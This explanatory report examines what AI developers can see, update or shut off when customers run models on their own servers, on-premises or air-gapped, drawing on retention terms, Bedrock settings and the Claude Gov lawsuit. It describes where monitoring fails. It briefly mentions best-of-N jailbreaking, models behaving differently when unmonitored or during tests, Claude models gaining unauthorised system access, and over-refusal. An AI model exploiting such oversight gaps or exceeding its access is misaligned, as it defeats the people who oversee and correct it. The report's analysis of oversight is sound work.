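# What AI developers cannot see when customers run their models: self-hosted, on-premises and air-gapped deployments

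## Where AI models run and how developers learn from use

A large AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of weights, the billions of numbers produced by training that a computer uses to turn a user's text into an answer. Anyone with a usable copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Most users never have a copy and rely on hosted deployment, in which they type a request, or prompt, into an app, the app sends it to servers that the developer or its cloud partner operates, and the servers send back an answer. Some organisations, including banks, hospitals, ministries and armies, prefer to run the model on their own machines, sometimes with no connection to the outside world.

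Where a model runs largely determines what its developer can learn about it. Developers say they make models safer through iterative deployment, releasing them in steps so that lessons from use can improve later models. Many of those lessons come from records on the developer's servers. When a customer runs the model, any records stay with the customer. The questions are how much feedback developers lose as a result, and whether reporting duties in contracts, licences or law can restore it.

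### One prompt through a hosted service

A hospital pharmacist might paste a patient's medication list into a hosted model and ask whether any of the drugs interact. The model might miss a dangerous combination.

Each request is tied to an account, so the developer knows which customer sent it and when. OpenAI classes this information as "system data", along with usage statistics, billing information and support requests. A developer could tell from system data that a hospital had doubled its traffic since the spring, but not what the hospital was asking.

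The next step is a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as violent or harmless. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models in its own cloud, runs prompts and answers through such checks in real time and filters them according to set thresholds. The check gives the company running it a label for the text. The pharmacist's question correctly passes. Classifiers, filters and monitors make up the safety stack, which runs around the model, is separate from its training, and is not included in a copy of its weights.

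Microsoft describes the models it hosts as stateless, meaning that they do not store prompts or answers. A later model can learn from an exchange only if someone keeps a record of it and uses it. The most direct use is training, but developers usually do not train on business customers' data. OpenAI, for example, has not trained on data sent through its programming interface since March 2023 unless the customer opts in. Consumers' chats are more available for training. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company may keep de-identified chats in its training pipelines for up to five years if the user allows it.

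A separate check screens the answer for harmful content before it is returned. A calm, well-phrased paragraph that leaves out a drug interaction does not count as harmful under this check, so it passes too.

A copy of the exchange now goes into a log. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, which may include the prompt, the response and the classifier's output. So the developer has evidence of the mistake but no particular reason to look at it.

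Abuse monitoring is the automated and human review of prompts and outputs to find prohibited use. At Microsoft, algorithms look for signs of recurring abuse and select a sample of the customer's prompts and answers, which other AI models review first. Human reviewers can open only material that the system has flagged or that belongs to a suspicious pattern, and they need a manager's approval each time. According to Microsoft, they then confirm or correct the classification, so human review can reveal both classifier errors and customer misuse. The pharmacist's exchange never reaches human review. Flagged material is also kept much longer than the rest. For consumer accounts, for example, Anthropic keeps the text of flagged chats for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven.

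The user's rating is the last point on the path. When someone clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic stores the entire related conversation for up to five years, and unlinks it from the user's identity before using it. The developer could then learn that the model had missed a drug interaction, but only if the pharmacist notices the mistake and is using the developer's own app. A hospital that reaches the model through its own software has no rating button unless it builds one.

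Even with everything switched on, hosting mostly helps the developer catch misuse. When the model gives an honest user a bad answer, the automatic steps don't catch it, and the developer finds out only if the user complains. Any estimate of how much feedback developers lose through self-hosting should start from this modest baseline.

### Why customers want local control

The pharmacist's question has also left a patient's medical details in another company's log for up to a month, which many customers cannot accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes talks with more than 100 of them, and with every American bank that regulators class as systemically important worldwide. Many said that strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports, so any person reviewing a flagged conversation must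 be one of their own. If they take on another company to hold sensitive data, they must also notify all their clients and update contracts. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) mentions customers in countries whose data-sovereignty rules require certain data to stay on the premises. A ministry that must function in a crisis also does not want to depend on a link that a broken cable, a supplier's decision or a foreign government's order could cut. Phillips (2026), in *Microsoft Sovereign Cloud adds governance, productivity and support for large AI models*, quotes the head of a Luxembourg telecoms company who calls digital sovereignty a strategic necessity for the country. An army has all of these reasons, and its prompts may themselves be military secrets.

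Cost is another reason to run models in-house. In *Model plane shifts on-prem as agentic AI favors owning compute*, Knight (2026) reports that Bryan Cantrill, technology chief of the hardware maker Oxide, considers economics still the main reason for bringing AI work in-house, with the location of the model a close second. TechTarget's *AWS AI Factories target hybrid cloud AI infrastructure* also names cost alongside data sovereignty. Cantrill sells the machines, and Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic all have products to promote, so their accounts of demand should be treated with some caution. The duties behind that demand are real, though, since a bank owes its clients secrecy whether or not a vendor profits from it. These customers accept monitoring but dispute who should hold the records. The enterprises that Anthropic consulted already monitor their own staff for insider threats and wanted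 help doing the same for AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own).

### Hosted, with less to see

Some customers get much of what they want without hosting the model themselves. Under zero data retention, a hosted provider agrees not to store a customer's prompts and outputs. OpenAI promises this to eligible business customers in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), except for images that may show child sexual abuse, which it must report by law. Real-time classifiers still run, as they do under the equivalent arrangement in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, but the developer has no stored text to review after the customer receives the answer.

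This arrangement can miss attacks spread across many requests, because a check that stores nothing examines each request separately. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. Each variation may look unremarkable alone. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic therefore required 30 days' retention for its most capable models, including from customers who had zero data retention on earlier ones. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's plan to look for patterns across requests without retaining data.

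Anthropic says it now lets eligible customers use zero data retention on some of these models for a limited time, as a bridge to a new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reported its public beta in November. Conversations are kept in the customer's own cloud storage and encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated systems search them for patterns, and alerts without prompts or responses go to the customer's security team. OpenAI's counterpart, Private Safety Processing, differs in that OpenAI itself receives the category and severity of each alert. The developer's staff cannot open the conversations in either system, although OpenAI's customers may choose to share them. The category and severity may be enough to justify suspending an account, but an engineer could learn very little from them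 about why the model went along with the request.

A developer may see fairly little of how its model is used when another company hosts it. When Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models, it does not make prompts and answers available to OpenAI. Pogorelec notes that on Amazon's Bedrock service and on Google-managed deployments, the cloud company operates Anthropic's new safeguards and all the data stays in that company's environment.

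### The same prompt on the customer's own server

In a self-hosted deployment, the customer, or a contractor working for it, runs the model on machines it controls. The simplest way to do this is with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, such as the gpt-oss models that OpenAI released in August 2025. If the hospital installs one, the pharmacist's question travels only over the building's internal network.

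Every step of the hosted path can still exist, but only if the hospital sets it up. Its IT department decides whether to install a classifier, whether to log prompts and for how long, who reads the log, and whether users get a rating button. The developer does not learn that the model made a mistake, and may not know that the hospital uses the model at all. The hospital could learn more than any hosted provider would, because it can compare the model's answer with the patient's chart and see what happened afterwards. Reporting duties are worth considering because self-hosting puts this evidence out of the developer's reach but does not necessarily destroy it.

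Software running on a customer's own machines may still send data back to its maker automatically, as when a phone app reports a crash. This data is called telemetry. A model's weights are only numbers and can't send anything, so any telemetry comes from the program that runs them. It goes to whoever made that program, who may not be the model's developer.

On-premises deployment, which is easy to confuse with self-hosting, means that the model runs in the customer's own data centre, whoever operates the equipment. A model can therefore be on-premises without being self-hosted. For example, since December 2026 Amazon has offered Claude on machines that Amazon operates in customers' data centres.

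A sovereign cloud is a cloud service kept under one country's legal and operational control. Phillips describes an example in Luxembourg, where Proximus combines its own sovereign-cloud expertise with Microsoft's technology. Sellers also use "sovereign" more loosely. SiliconANGLE's opinion piece *What is sovereign AI* (2026) argues that "sovereign AI" has come to mean little more than data residency, the choice of a region in which to store data. Data residency can fall well short of national control. OpenAI, for example, will store a customer's content in Australia, Canada or Japan, but does not offer to run the model there and may process the content elsewhere. Data residency still affects what the developer sees, because customers choosing a region outside the United States generally need approval for zero data retention or a similar limit on monitoring, which tends to leave the developer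 with fewer logs.

### Behind an air gap

The pharmacist might instead work at a military hospital with an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet or to the developer. Large models can run on such networks. In February 2026, Phillips announced that qualified customers could run them on their own hardware, fully disconnected, through Microsoft's Foundry Local product.

Running disconnected need not change what is recorded, but it changes how the records leave the customer's site. Microsoft documents local monitoring and on-demand log collection for Azure Local, the underlying platform, when it runs disconnected. It warns that customers who choose the air-gapped option always have to carry data in and out, including software updates and logs for support. In one support procedure for the same platform, the customer files a ticket, copies the requested diagnostic data to a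 second machine that has a connection, and sends it to Microsoft from there.

That route works for equipment faults, but it would be little help with the missed drug interaction, because the server was working normally. Fixes would also be delayed. If the developer learned of the mistake from another customer and corrected it in a new version, the military hospital would keep using the old version until somebody brought in the new one.

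The table shows who holds each record of the pharmacist's question. The hosted column applies when the developer runs the service on default settings.

| Record | Hosted by the developer | Customer's own server | Air-gapped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account and usage data | Developer | Customer | Customer |
| Classifier labels | Developer | Customer, if it installed a classifier | Customer, if it installed a classifier |
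| Text of prompt and answer | Developer, for up to about 30 days unless flagged | Customer, if it keeps logs | Customer, if it keeps logs |
| Reviewer's judgement | Developer, for flagged material only | Customer, if it assigns a reviewer | Customer, if it assigns a reviewer with the right clearance |
| User's rating | Developer, if the user works in its app | Customer, if it built a rating button | Customer, if it built a rating button |
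| Fault logs | Developer | Customer; software makers receive telemetry or whatever the customer sends | Customer; software makers receive only what someone carries out |

Suppose finally that the patient takes both drugs and falls ill. This is an incident, meaning an event in which a model's behaviour or use caused harm or nearly did. A developer can discover incidents on its own systems through its own records. Anthropic, for instance, disclosed three on 30 July 2026 in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. To learn of the incident at the military hospital, the developer needs a feedback channel, meaning any route by which word of a model's behaviour reaches it. This could be a support ticket or a forward-deployed engineer, a vendor's employee who works inside the customer's organisation and might hear about the patient from colleagues there. Either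 way, someone has to connect the illness with the model's answer, think it worth reporting, and have permission to report it outside the hospital.

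## What a developer can see, change or stop in each kind of deployment

A developer that runs its own service does not have to wait for the hospital to report the missed drug interaction. It can search its logs, replace the model with a better one or, if a customer is doing something dangerous, cut that customer off. People tend to call all of this "access", but a developer can lose one part of it and keep the rest. It helps to separate five powers:

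- reading content, which means examining prompts and answers after the user has received the answer, whether a person or a program does the examining
- seeing usage counts, such as how many requests each customer sends and to which model
- running the safety stack, which includes deciding how strict its filters are
- updating the model, which means putting new weights in place of the old ones
- shutting the model off, for one customer or for everybody

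The table shows who holds each power under normal terms. "Customer" includes any contractor working for the customer. An API is the interface a customer's software uses to send requests to a hosted model. In cloud resale, a cloud company offers another firm's model on its own servers.

| Deployment | Read content | See usage counts | Run the safety stack | Update the model | Shut it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
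| Consumer app | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Ordinary API | Developer, for about 30 days | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Zero data retention | Customer only, with exceptions | Developer | Developer, in real time | Developer | Developer |
| Cloud resale | Cloud company, for some models | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company, using the developer's models | Cloud company |
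| Vendor-operated racks on the customer's premises | Customer only, according to the vendor | Probably the vendor | Unclear | Vendor, using the developer's models | Probably the vendor |
| Disconnected cloud | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer, using files from the vendor | Customer |
| Classified network | Customer | Customer, apparently | Customer | Customer, using the developer's models | Customer |
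| Open weights | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer, if a newer version exists | Customer |

In consumer apps and ordinary APIs, the developer can see what the model does, change the model and stop it, although it rarely reads an ordinary exchange like the pharmacist's. The developer can do little except make new versions when the model runs in a disconnected cloud or has open weights. In arrangements between these extremes, the developer keeps some of these powers and loses others.

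### Zero data retention and its exceptions

Under zero data retention, the developer loses the ability to read content but keeps nearly all its other controls. It still runs real-time classifiers, counts requests, decides which models to offer and can suspend the account. Anthropic gives some customers a temporary exemption from storage on its most capable models, which it may also withdraw, for example after misuse.

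The promise not to store anything has exceptions. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, documents them for Bedrock, the service through which it resells models. According to AWS's *Data retention*, customers can turn off a setting that saves responses for them to fetch later, but with some models the text may still be kept for safety review. Only a separate mode called "none" guarantees that AWS stores nothing. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* also describes an exception, like OpenAI's, for images that may show child sexual abuse.

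The largest exception concerns the most capable models. Bedrock has four retention modes, from strict to permissive. Under "none", AWS stores nothing. Under "default", the model's own terms apply, and AWS may keep text to prevent abuse. A third mode also lets AWS staff read stored text, and a fourth was designed to let AWS share it with the model's developer. Each model has a minimum mode, and Bedrock refuses requests from customers whose setting is stricter. Anthropic's Claude Fable models require the mode that permits review by AWS, so a bank that has chosen "none" gets an error when it tries to use them. Anthropic can thus make monitoring a condition of access without seeing any of the text, because AWS does the monitoring.

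Anthropic was originally entitled to see more. When Claude Fable 5 reached Bedrock in June 2026, AWS told customers to select the sharing mode, which allowed Bedrock to pass their prompts and answers to Anthropic, which could keep them for 30 days and have people review them. A critic quoted by InfoQ (2026) complained that security teams had received no advance notice. The service also logged its activity separately from ordinary Bedrock, so a company's existing security alerts could miss the change. A customer's security staff could therefore be wrong about what the developer was entitled to see.

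*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that by September Anthropic was backing away from the requirement after enterprises objected. AWS now calls the sharing mode a legacy setting and says that Bedrock does not share content with developers. AWS itself keeps all Fable traffic for up to 30 days. Its classifiers search this traffic for abuse, and its staff may review anything flagged. Customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's new monitoring system, have zero data retention until 31 December 2026. For OpenAI's models on Bedrock, except the open-weight ones, AWS keeps only the traffic that classifiers flag, also for up to 30 days, and eligible customers can ask for zero retention.

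In about six months, Anthropic went from having a right to review Fable prompts on Bedrock to having no access to them. Only the terms changed, and the model was still running in Amazon's cloud.

On Bedrock, AWS runs each developer's models in a dedicated account that the developer cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. If AWS's abuse checks suggest a violation, it emails the customer for an explanation. It may suspend access to one model or the whole service if the customer has broken the rules or does not reply. Anthropic therefore depends on AWS to detect and respond to misuse of Claude on Bedrock.

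### Claude and OpenAI models on AWS AI Factories

An AI Factory puts part of Amazon's cloud in the customer's building. The customer supplies floor space and power, and AWS installs the chips, network and storage, then operates them for that customer alone or for a group the customer chooses, such as several agencies of one government. Amazon has offered Claude on customers' premises this way since December 2026. AWS lists OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's, and Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) describes both as becoming available. The customer's staff use the models through the same Bedrock interface as in the public cloud.

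AWS operates the machines but says it cannot read what passes through them. Its Nitro system of hardware and firmware blocks access to customers' workloads, including by AWS staff. Amazon calls this "Zero Operator Access". It says the latest version covers the chips that run the model, and that model developers have no access to customers' content either.

A technical barrier of this kind is worth more than a promise to delete logs, because a promise depends on AWS continuing to keep it. So far, the evidence for the barrier comes from AWS. In *Claude on-premises*, Cornelißen (2026) looked for an independent audit and found none. There is also little operating experience. Amazon describes the three customers it names, the Turkish bank Akbank, the Brazilian legal software company Forlex and the energy company Petrobras, as "looking to" bring Claude on-premises. American law can also require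 US companies to hand over data they control. Cornelißen points out that the announcements leave unclear how far this requirement applies when the operator says it has no technical means of reading the data.

AWS controls much more of the installation than it can see. Wheatley (2026) explains in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* that AWS operates the installation and manages its lifecycle. According to Cornelißen, new models arrive when AWS releases them in its ordinary regions, and the vendors decide which countries get which models. Neither company has said that the customer owns the weights or can take them elsewhere. The customer has no say if the vendors withdraw a model or a government bans its export. Anthropic's control is less direct. It decides which models to supply, and AWS had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before offering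 them.

It is less certain who can see usage counts. KBY Technologies' *Claude On Premises* (2026), a trade guide, advises customers to ask AWS what logs, metrics or telemetry leave the building. Some probably do, because AWS guarantees a level of service and offers to add capacity as use grows, which would be difficult without knowing how busy the machines are. AWS can measure that without reading any text. It is unclear whether Anthropic or OpenAI receives any of these figures.

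It is also unclear which safety checks run on-premises. Amazon promises the same Bedrock capabilities there as in its public cloud, which suggests that automated abuse checks could run. Those checks can block a request or alert the customer, but if nobody outside the building can see the flagged text, the developer can't use them to find out what its model did.

It is also unclear whether Fable's 30-day retention rule applies in an AI Factory. Anthropic applies the rule only to models it designates as especially capable, currently the Fable and Mythos lines, so it does not affect customers using Claude Opus, Sonnet or Haiku. Fable is available on-premises in a limited number of regions, according to Wheatley. Anthropic says its policies apply to these models on every platform that offers them. It does not list AI Factories separately, but it does list Bedrock, through which AI Factories deliver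 Claude.

On a plain reading, then, the rule applies. On Bedrock, this means that AWS stores the text and its staff may read what the classifiers flag, but AWS tells AI Factory customers that nobody at AWS can access their workloads. These statements cannot both be fully true of Fable in an AI Factory. The companies could keep the text inside the customer's building for programs to search, which is close to the design of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, or they could exempt these customers from retention. As of early December 2026, the published terms do not settle this, so a customer that wants Fable on-premises should ask for an answer in its contract.

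### Claude Gov and the court's findings

The best evidence about a developer's powers over a model that a government uses comes from a lawsuit. The US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) has used Claude Gov, Anthropic's set of models for national security users, through other companies' platforms since March 2025. In negotiations over a new deployment, the department asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In February and March 2026, the government designated the company a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

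Anthropic sued, and in August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in its favour on most of its claims (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Much of the case concerned what the company could do to a model after delivery. The government's reasons came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, that the model might contain backdoors, and that it could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data.

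The evidence showed that Anthropic could do very little. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything or affect the model's behaviour. Anthropic cannot access the scores or see the department's prompts.

Anthropic also cannot correct a model it has already delivered. Deployed models do not change on their own. To improve one, Anthropic must train a new model and the customer must replace the old one with it. Before the switch, cloud providers and the department run their own security tests and evaluations. Anthropic does not supervise this testing and only responds to feedback and requests.

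Anthropic cannot shut the model down remotely. When the department decided to stop using Claude, its chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had repeatedly offered to help with such a removal.

These facts came largely from Anthropic's own declarations, and the company stood to benefit from looking powerless. The government had a strong reason to contradict them and was well placed to do so, since the models were running on its systems, but it offered no evidence against them. By August it had backed away from its claim about backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. The court accepted facts that both sides had stopped disputing, which is weaker evidence than an engineering inspection but much stronger than a company's marketing.

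The findings do not rule out a flaw already in the weights when the model was delivered. A model that had learned a hidden behaviour in training could act on it without any connection to its developer. The department's main protection against this is testing before use, and the court noted that the government had not explained in the record why such testing would be insufficient.

Anthropic's lack of access helped its case, and other developers are likely to notice. The supply chain statute concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system in order to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" it. A suspicious customer could see usage reports sent to the vendor as surveillance, a remote off switch as a means of denial, and an automatic update as a route for sabotage. The statute applies only to adversaries, and the court held that Anthropic did not fit the definition.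 Still, a developer that had kept the powers that help it learn from deployment would have found the memo harder to answer.

Anthropic's restrictions on use were much weaker as a result. The court described them as purely contractual because the company had no technical way to enforce them and could not directly see how the department used the model. If an agency had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would not have received any log or alert revealing it. Michael said that in a December 2025 meeting Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the department call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. Under that arrangement, Anthropic would still have depended on the department to call.

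Anthropic has about as much technical control over a delivered copy of Claude Gov as OpenAI has over a downloaded copy of gpt-oss, its open-weight model. The difference is that Anthropic knows who the customer is, has agreed terms of use with them, and may hear from them when something needs fixing.

### Google's classified agreement

Google agreed to terms with the Pentagon that Anthropic had refused. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google agreed in April 2026 to let the military use its Gemini model for "all lawful use", including in classified settings. A source confirmed the agreement to Axios, but most of what the public knows about its terms comes from a report by The Information. The full details are classified, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, so any account of them is provisional.

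According to Engadget, an anonymous source suggested that Google and the Pentagon had agreed that Gemini should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or to run autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But Google has no right to control or veto lawful government operational decisions, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Axios contrasts this with OpenAI, which says it retains full discretion over its safety mechanisms.

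On an ordinary hosted service, the developer both operates the safety filters and decides how strict they are. Under the reported terms of this agreement, Google may still build and maintain the filters, but the government can have them changed. Requests for changes might give Google some feedback, because an engineer who loosens a filter needs to know what it was wrongly blocking. Google would learn very little from a request to switch a filter off altogether.

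The veto clause concerns what Google is allowed to do, and the reports do not establish what it is able to do. Google may have a technical means of stopping the model that it has promised not to use, or it may have no such means. Anthropic, by contrast, had written restrictions on Claude Gov but no means of enforcing them. Finding out what a developer can see or stop therefore requires checking the contract and the technology separately. In Google's case, the public has a partial account of the contract and almost no information about the technology.

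Other suppliers will probably face similar terms. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, instructed the department to include an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. According to undisputed testimony in Anthropic's lawsuit, he later told the company that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. A developer that demands more visibility than its rivals now risks losing the sale, at least with this customer. Close to 600 Google employees signed an open letter against their company's deal, according to Fortune (2026), but management went ahead. In 2018 a staff revolt had led Google not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage.

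### When the type of deployment is a poor guide

A bank might use a hosted model with zero data retention, while a clinic runs an open-weight model on its own server and sends the developer its complete logs every month, with patients' names removed. The developer would get traffic figures and classifier labels from the bank, but it would know much more about how its model behaves at the clinic. If the clinic included medical outcomes, the developer could also learn which wrong answers had harmed someone.

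If both models had the same dangerous fault, the developer could withdraw the bank's model that afternoon, but it could only write to the clinic and ask it to replace its model.

The clinic also decides what goes into the logs it shares, and it can stop sharing them. A clinic that is embarrassed by a mistake or worried about being sued might leave out the week when the mistake happened. The developer can therefore receive detailed logs and still misjudge how often the model fails.

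Where a model runs is also an unreliable guide to what its developer can see. Anthropic sees no text from a bank that runs Claude Opus in its own building in an AI Factory, and none from a bank that uses it in Amazon's buildings through Bedrock with retention set to "none". Two services that a customer can buy through AWS also differ. Anthropic processes the data and manages the limits on use on Claude Platform on AWS, whereas AWS does both on Bedrock, according to a comparison by Anthropic. What the developer can see may vary within one organisation too. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* explains how a customer with zero retention can switch on 30-day storage for a single workspace, one division of its account, to use a model that requires it.

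Claude Gov is hard to classify because the department gets it through partner companies' platforms. The model is self-hosted if those companies count as the department's contractors, but not if they count as cloud companies reselling it. Anthropic cannot read the prompts or stop the model in either case.

A reporting duty is only useful if it falls on someone who has something to report, so anyone drafting one would do better to start from what each party can see. On Bedrock, AWS keeps up to a month of most customers' Fable traffic and could report what it finds there. In an AI Factory, if AWS's description is accurate, neither AWS nor the developer could detect a bad answer by reading it, so the duty would have to fall on the customer. Claude Gov already has a record of risk scores, and whoever controls it could share totals with Anthropic without revealing any prompts.

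## The argument that developers make AI safe by learning from deployment

Reporting duties are worthwhile only if developers can use what they learn to make models safer. OpenAI has argued since 2022 that they can. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reviewed two years of offering GPT-3 through an API and concluded that deployment had taught the company far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have. Its *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) explained that this is because no laboratory can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a model.

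OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, also from 2023, added a longer-term purpose. OpenAI uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. The company wanted to deploy weaker systems first and learn from them in a "tight feedback loop", so that society would not have only "one shot to get it right". In *How we think about safety and alignment*, from 2025, OpenAI wrote that it now saw progress as continuous and that in such a world "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

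Anthropic's 30-day storage rule for its most capable models rests on part of the same reasoning, but its purpose is to catch misuse. OpenAI makes the broader claim that watching today's model makes the next one safer. Spelled out, its argument has six premises:

1. Some failures appear only when people use the model.
2. The developer finds out about them.
3. The use that the developer sees resembles the use that it does not see.
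4. The developer can correct the model.
5. The correction reaches the copies that people are running.
6. The lessons still hold for stronger models.

OpenAI says little about how a correction reaches running copies, probably because on its own servers this happens as soon as the company installs the new version. A footnote to the 2022 statement warns that its lessons are most relevant to developers who also deploy through an API. Failures still appear in use when customers host the model themselves. The main difference is that the developer is less likely to find out about them and to get its correction installed.

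### Failures that appear only in use

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives several reasons why testing before release misses dangers. Testers cannot try every application. Some failures occur only when the model interacts with another system, such as a hospital's prescribing software, and some harms take a long time to build up. A deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it ends. A model can also become more capable after release, when somebody finds a better way to prompt it or connects it to new tools.

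More testing would not replace what developers learn from deployment. Testing can show that a failure is possible, but it takes real use to show how often it happens, and developers need to know that when deciding what to fix first. Some of the misuse OpenAI found in GPT-3's first two years, such as spam for dubious medical products, would not have been hard to imagine. But OpenAI says it was surprised by how common some kinds of misuse were, even though it had anticipated them.

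All of this applies equally to a model that runs on a customer's premises. The military hospital may connect its copy to a records system that the developer has never seen, and its staff may keep building tools around the model for years. If anything, a developer would have more to discover there than on a hosted service.

### Whether the developer finds out

OpenAI says it can monitor for misuse and act on it because it offers its most capable models through its own services and API. Even then, it will usually miss a bad answer given to an honest user, like the pharmacist. When a customer runs the model itself, the developer also loses the automatic monitoring and depends on what the customer passes on.

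Complaints do get through when a failure stops people from working. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. According to Anthropic's evidence, quoted by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the company worked promptly with its partners and the government once it became aware of the problem. A refusal is about the easiest failure to report, because the user knows immediately that something is wrong. The pharmacist's answer, by contrast, looked fine. Somebody who asks for help with a crime and gets it has a strong reason not to report it. A developer that depends on complaints will therefore hear a lot about excessive caution and very little about excessive permissiveness, and it may loosen its models as a result.

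Anthropic also told the court that, outside the negotiations over restrictions, it had "only ever received positive feedback about Claude's performance" from government customers. Claude may well have performed very well, but Anthropic cannot see the Department of War's prompts or risk scores, so it would have heard much the same if Claude had failed seriously and nobody had reported it.

These gaps would matter less if self-hosting customers used the model much as everyone else does. The weights can be identical, and a military pharmacist probably asks many ordinary questions. But some customers keep developers from seeing their traffic because their work is unusual, and a deceptive model might behave differently if it could tell that nobody was monitoring it. The developer can't easily check whether the two groups' traffic is similar, because it sees only one group's.

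### Correcting the model

Developers have had some success learning from deployment. One of OpenAI's main sources of data for improving GPT-4's accuracy was ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as incorrect. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce factual content.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unusually complete example of learning from deployment. During limited use inside the company, a model built to work alone for long periods misbehaved in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It then improved the model's training, added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions, and restored limited access. OpenAI found that models which improved on the new tests also behaved more safely in real use.

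A correction may cover little more than the cases that prompted it. OpenAI tested its new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. This test is good evidence about known failures but weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet.

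Developers also need detailed records to replay a failure. OpenAI had its own records and still could not reconstruct the original conditions perfectly. A self-hosting customer might send only two sentences in a support ticket because the prompt contained a patient's details or a military secret. If the customer has fine-tuned the model (trained it further on its own data), the developer may be unable to reproduce the fault on the original weights. But if the customer provides a full account, the developer can retrain the model as well as it could for a hosted customer. Self-hosting therefore weakens this premise less than it reduces the developer's chances of learning about the failure at all.

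### Why released models are hard to patch or recall

On a hosted service, the developer changes what is on the server and the next request gets the new version. The developer can also contain a problem without waiting for new weights, while it works on a proper repair. O'Brien and colleagues sort the available measures into five kinds: blocking particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing or filtering some of its abilities, prohibiting certain uses, and shutting it down.

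Even a developer that hosts its own model may hesitate to restrict it, because customers come to depend on it. In one scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, the developer limits use for several months but exempts approved customers doing safety-critical work, such as emergency services. A hospital might get the same exemption, and would then be exposed to the faulty behaviour for longer than a marketing agency.

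The measures O'Brien and colleagues propose all depend on controlling access to the model. The researchers exclude open-source models from their proposals because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable. Once a customer holds the weights, the developer can suggest installing a filter or blocking a user, but only the customer can do it.

The developer's main remedy is then to train a new model. A maker of ordinary software can often send out a patch that replaces a few faulty lines, but a model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers acting together, so there is no faulty line to replace. Anthropic therefore trains a complete replacement, as the California court found.

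The developer also cannot recall the old version. A carmaker can recall a car because it knows roughly who owns each one, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can copy the weights file, rename it or build it into another product without telling the developer. The developer can remove the file from its own website and ask other sites to do the same, but copies already downloaded will work for as long as there is hardware to run them. If the developer has a contract with the customer, it can at least ask the customer to delete the file, but it usually cannot check whether the customer has done so.

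OpenAI recognised part of this problem in 2025, when it called for remote monitoring and reliable fail-safes as AI spreads to personal devices and other hardware outside central servers. Some customers would regard both as threats. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic defended itself against the Pentagon partly by telling a federal appeals court in April that it had no "kill switch".

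Air-gapped deployments get new models late. The customer has to approve each one after the developer trains it. The tests for Claude Gov, for example, use prompts that imitate real work and compare the new model's answers with a baseline and with human answers. Somebody must then carry the files onto the disconnected network.

The court's order does not specify how long approval takes, but the government's attempt to drop Claude in early 2026 gives a rough idea of how quickly agencies can change models. The Treasury had removed Anthropic's models from its systems by the end of the following week, while the Department of War gave its components 180 days to do so. That deadline applied to all the department's systems, air-gapped or not, and its leaders badly wanted to remove the model. Agencies are unlikely to give the same attention to a fault that nobody on site has noticed.

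Some customers never replace their copy of a model. They may have built software around the old model's behavior, the new model may need larger machines, or the person who installed the old one may have left. Customers can also have good reasons to wait. The model stays as it was when they tested it, and they avoid bad updates, such as the overly flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released and withdrew in 2025.

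### The loop as a product of probabilities

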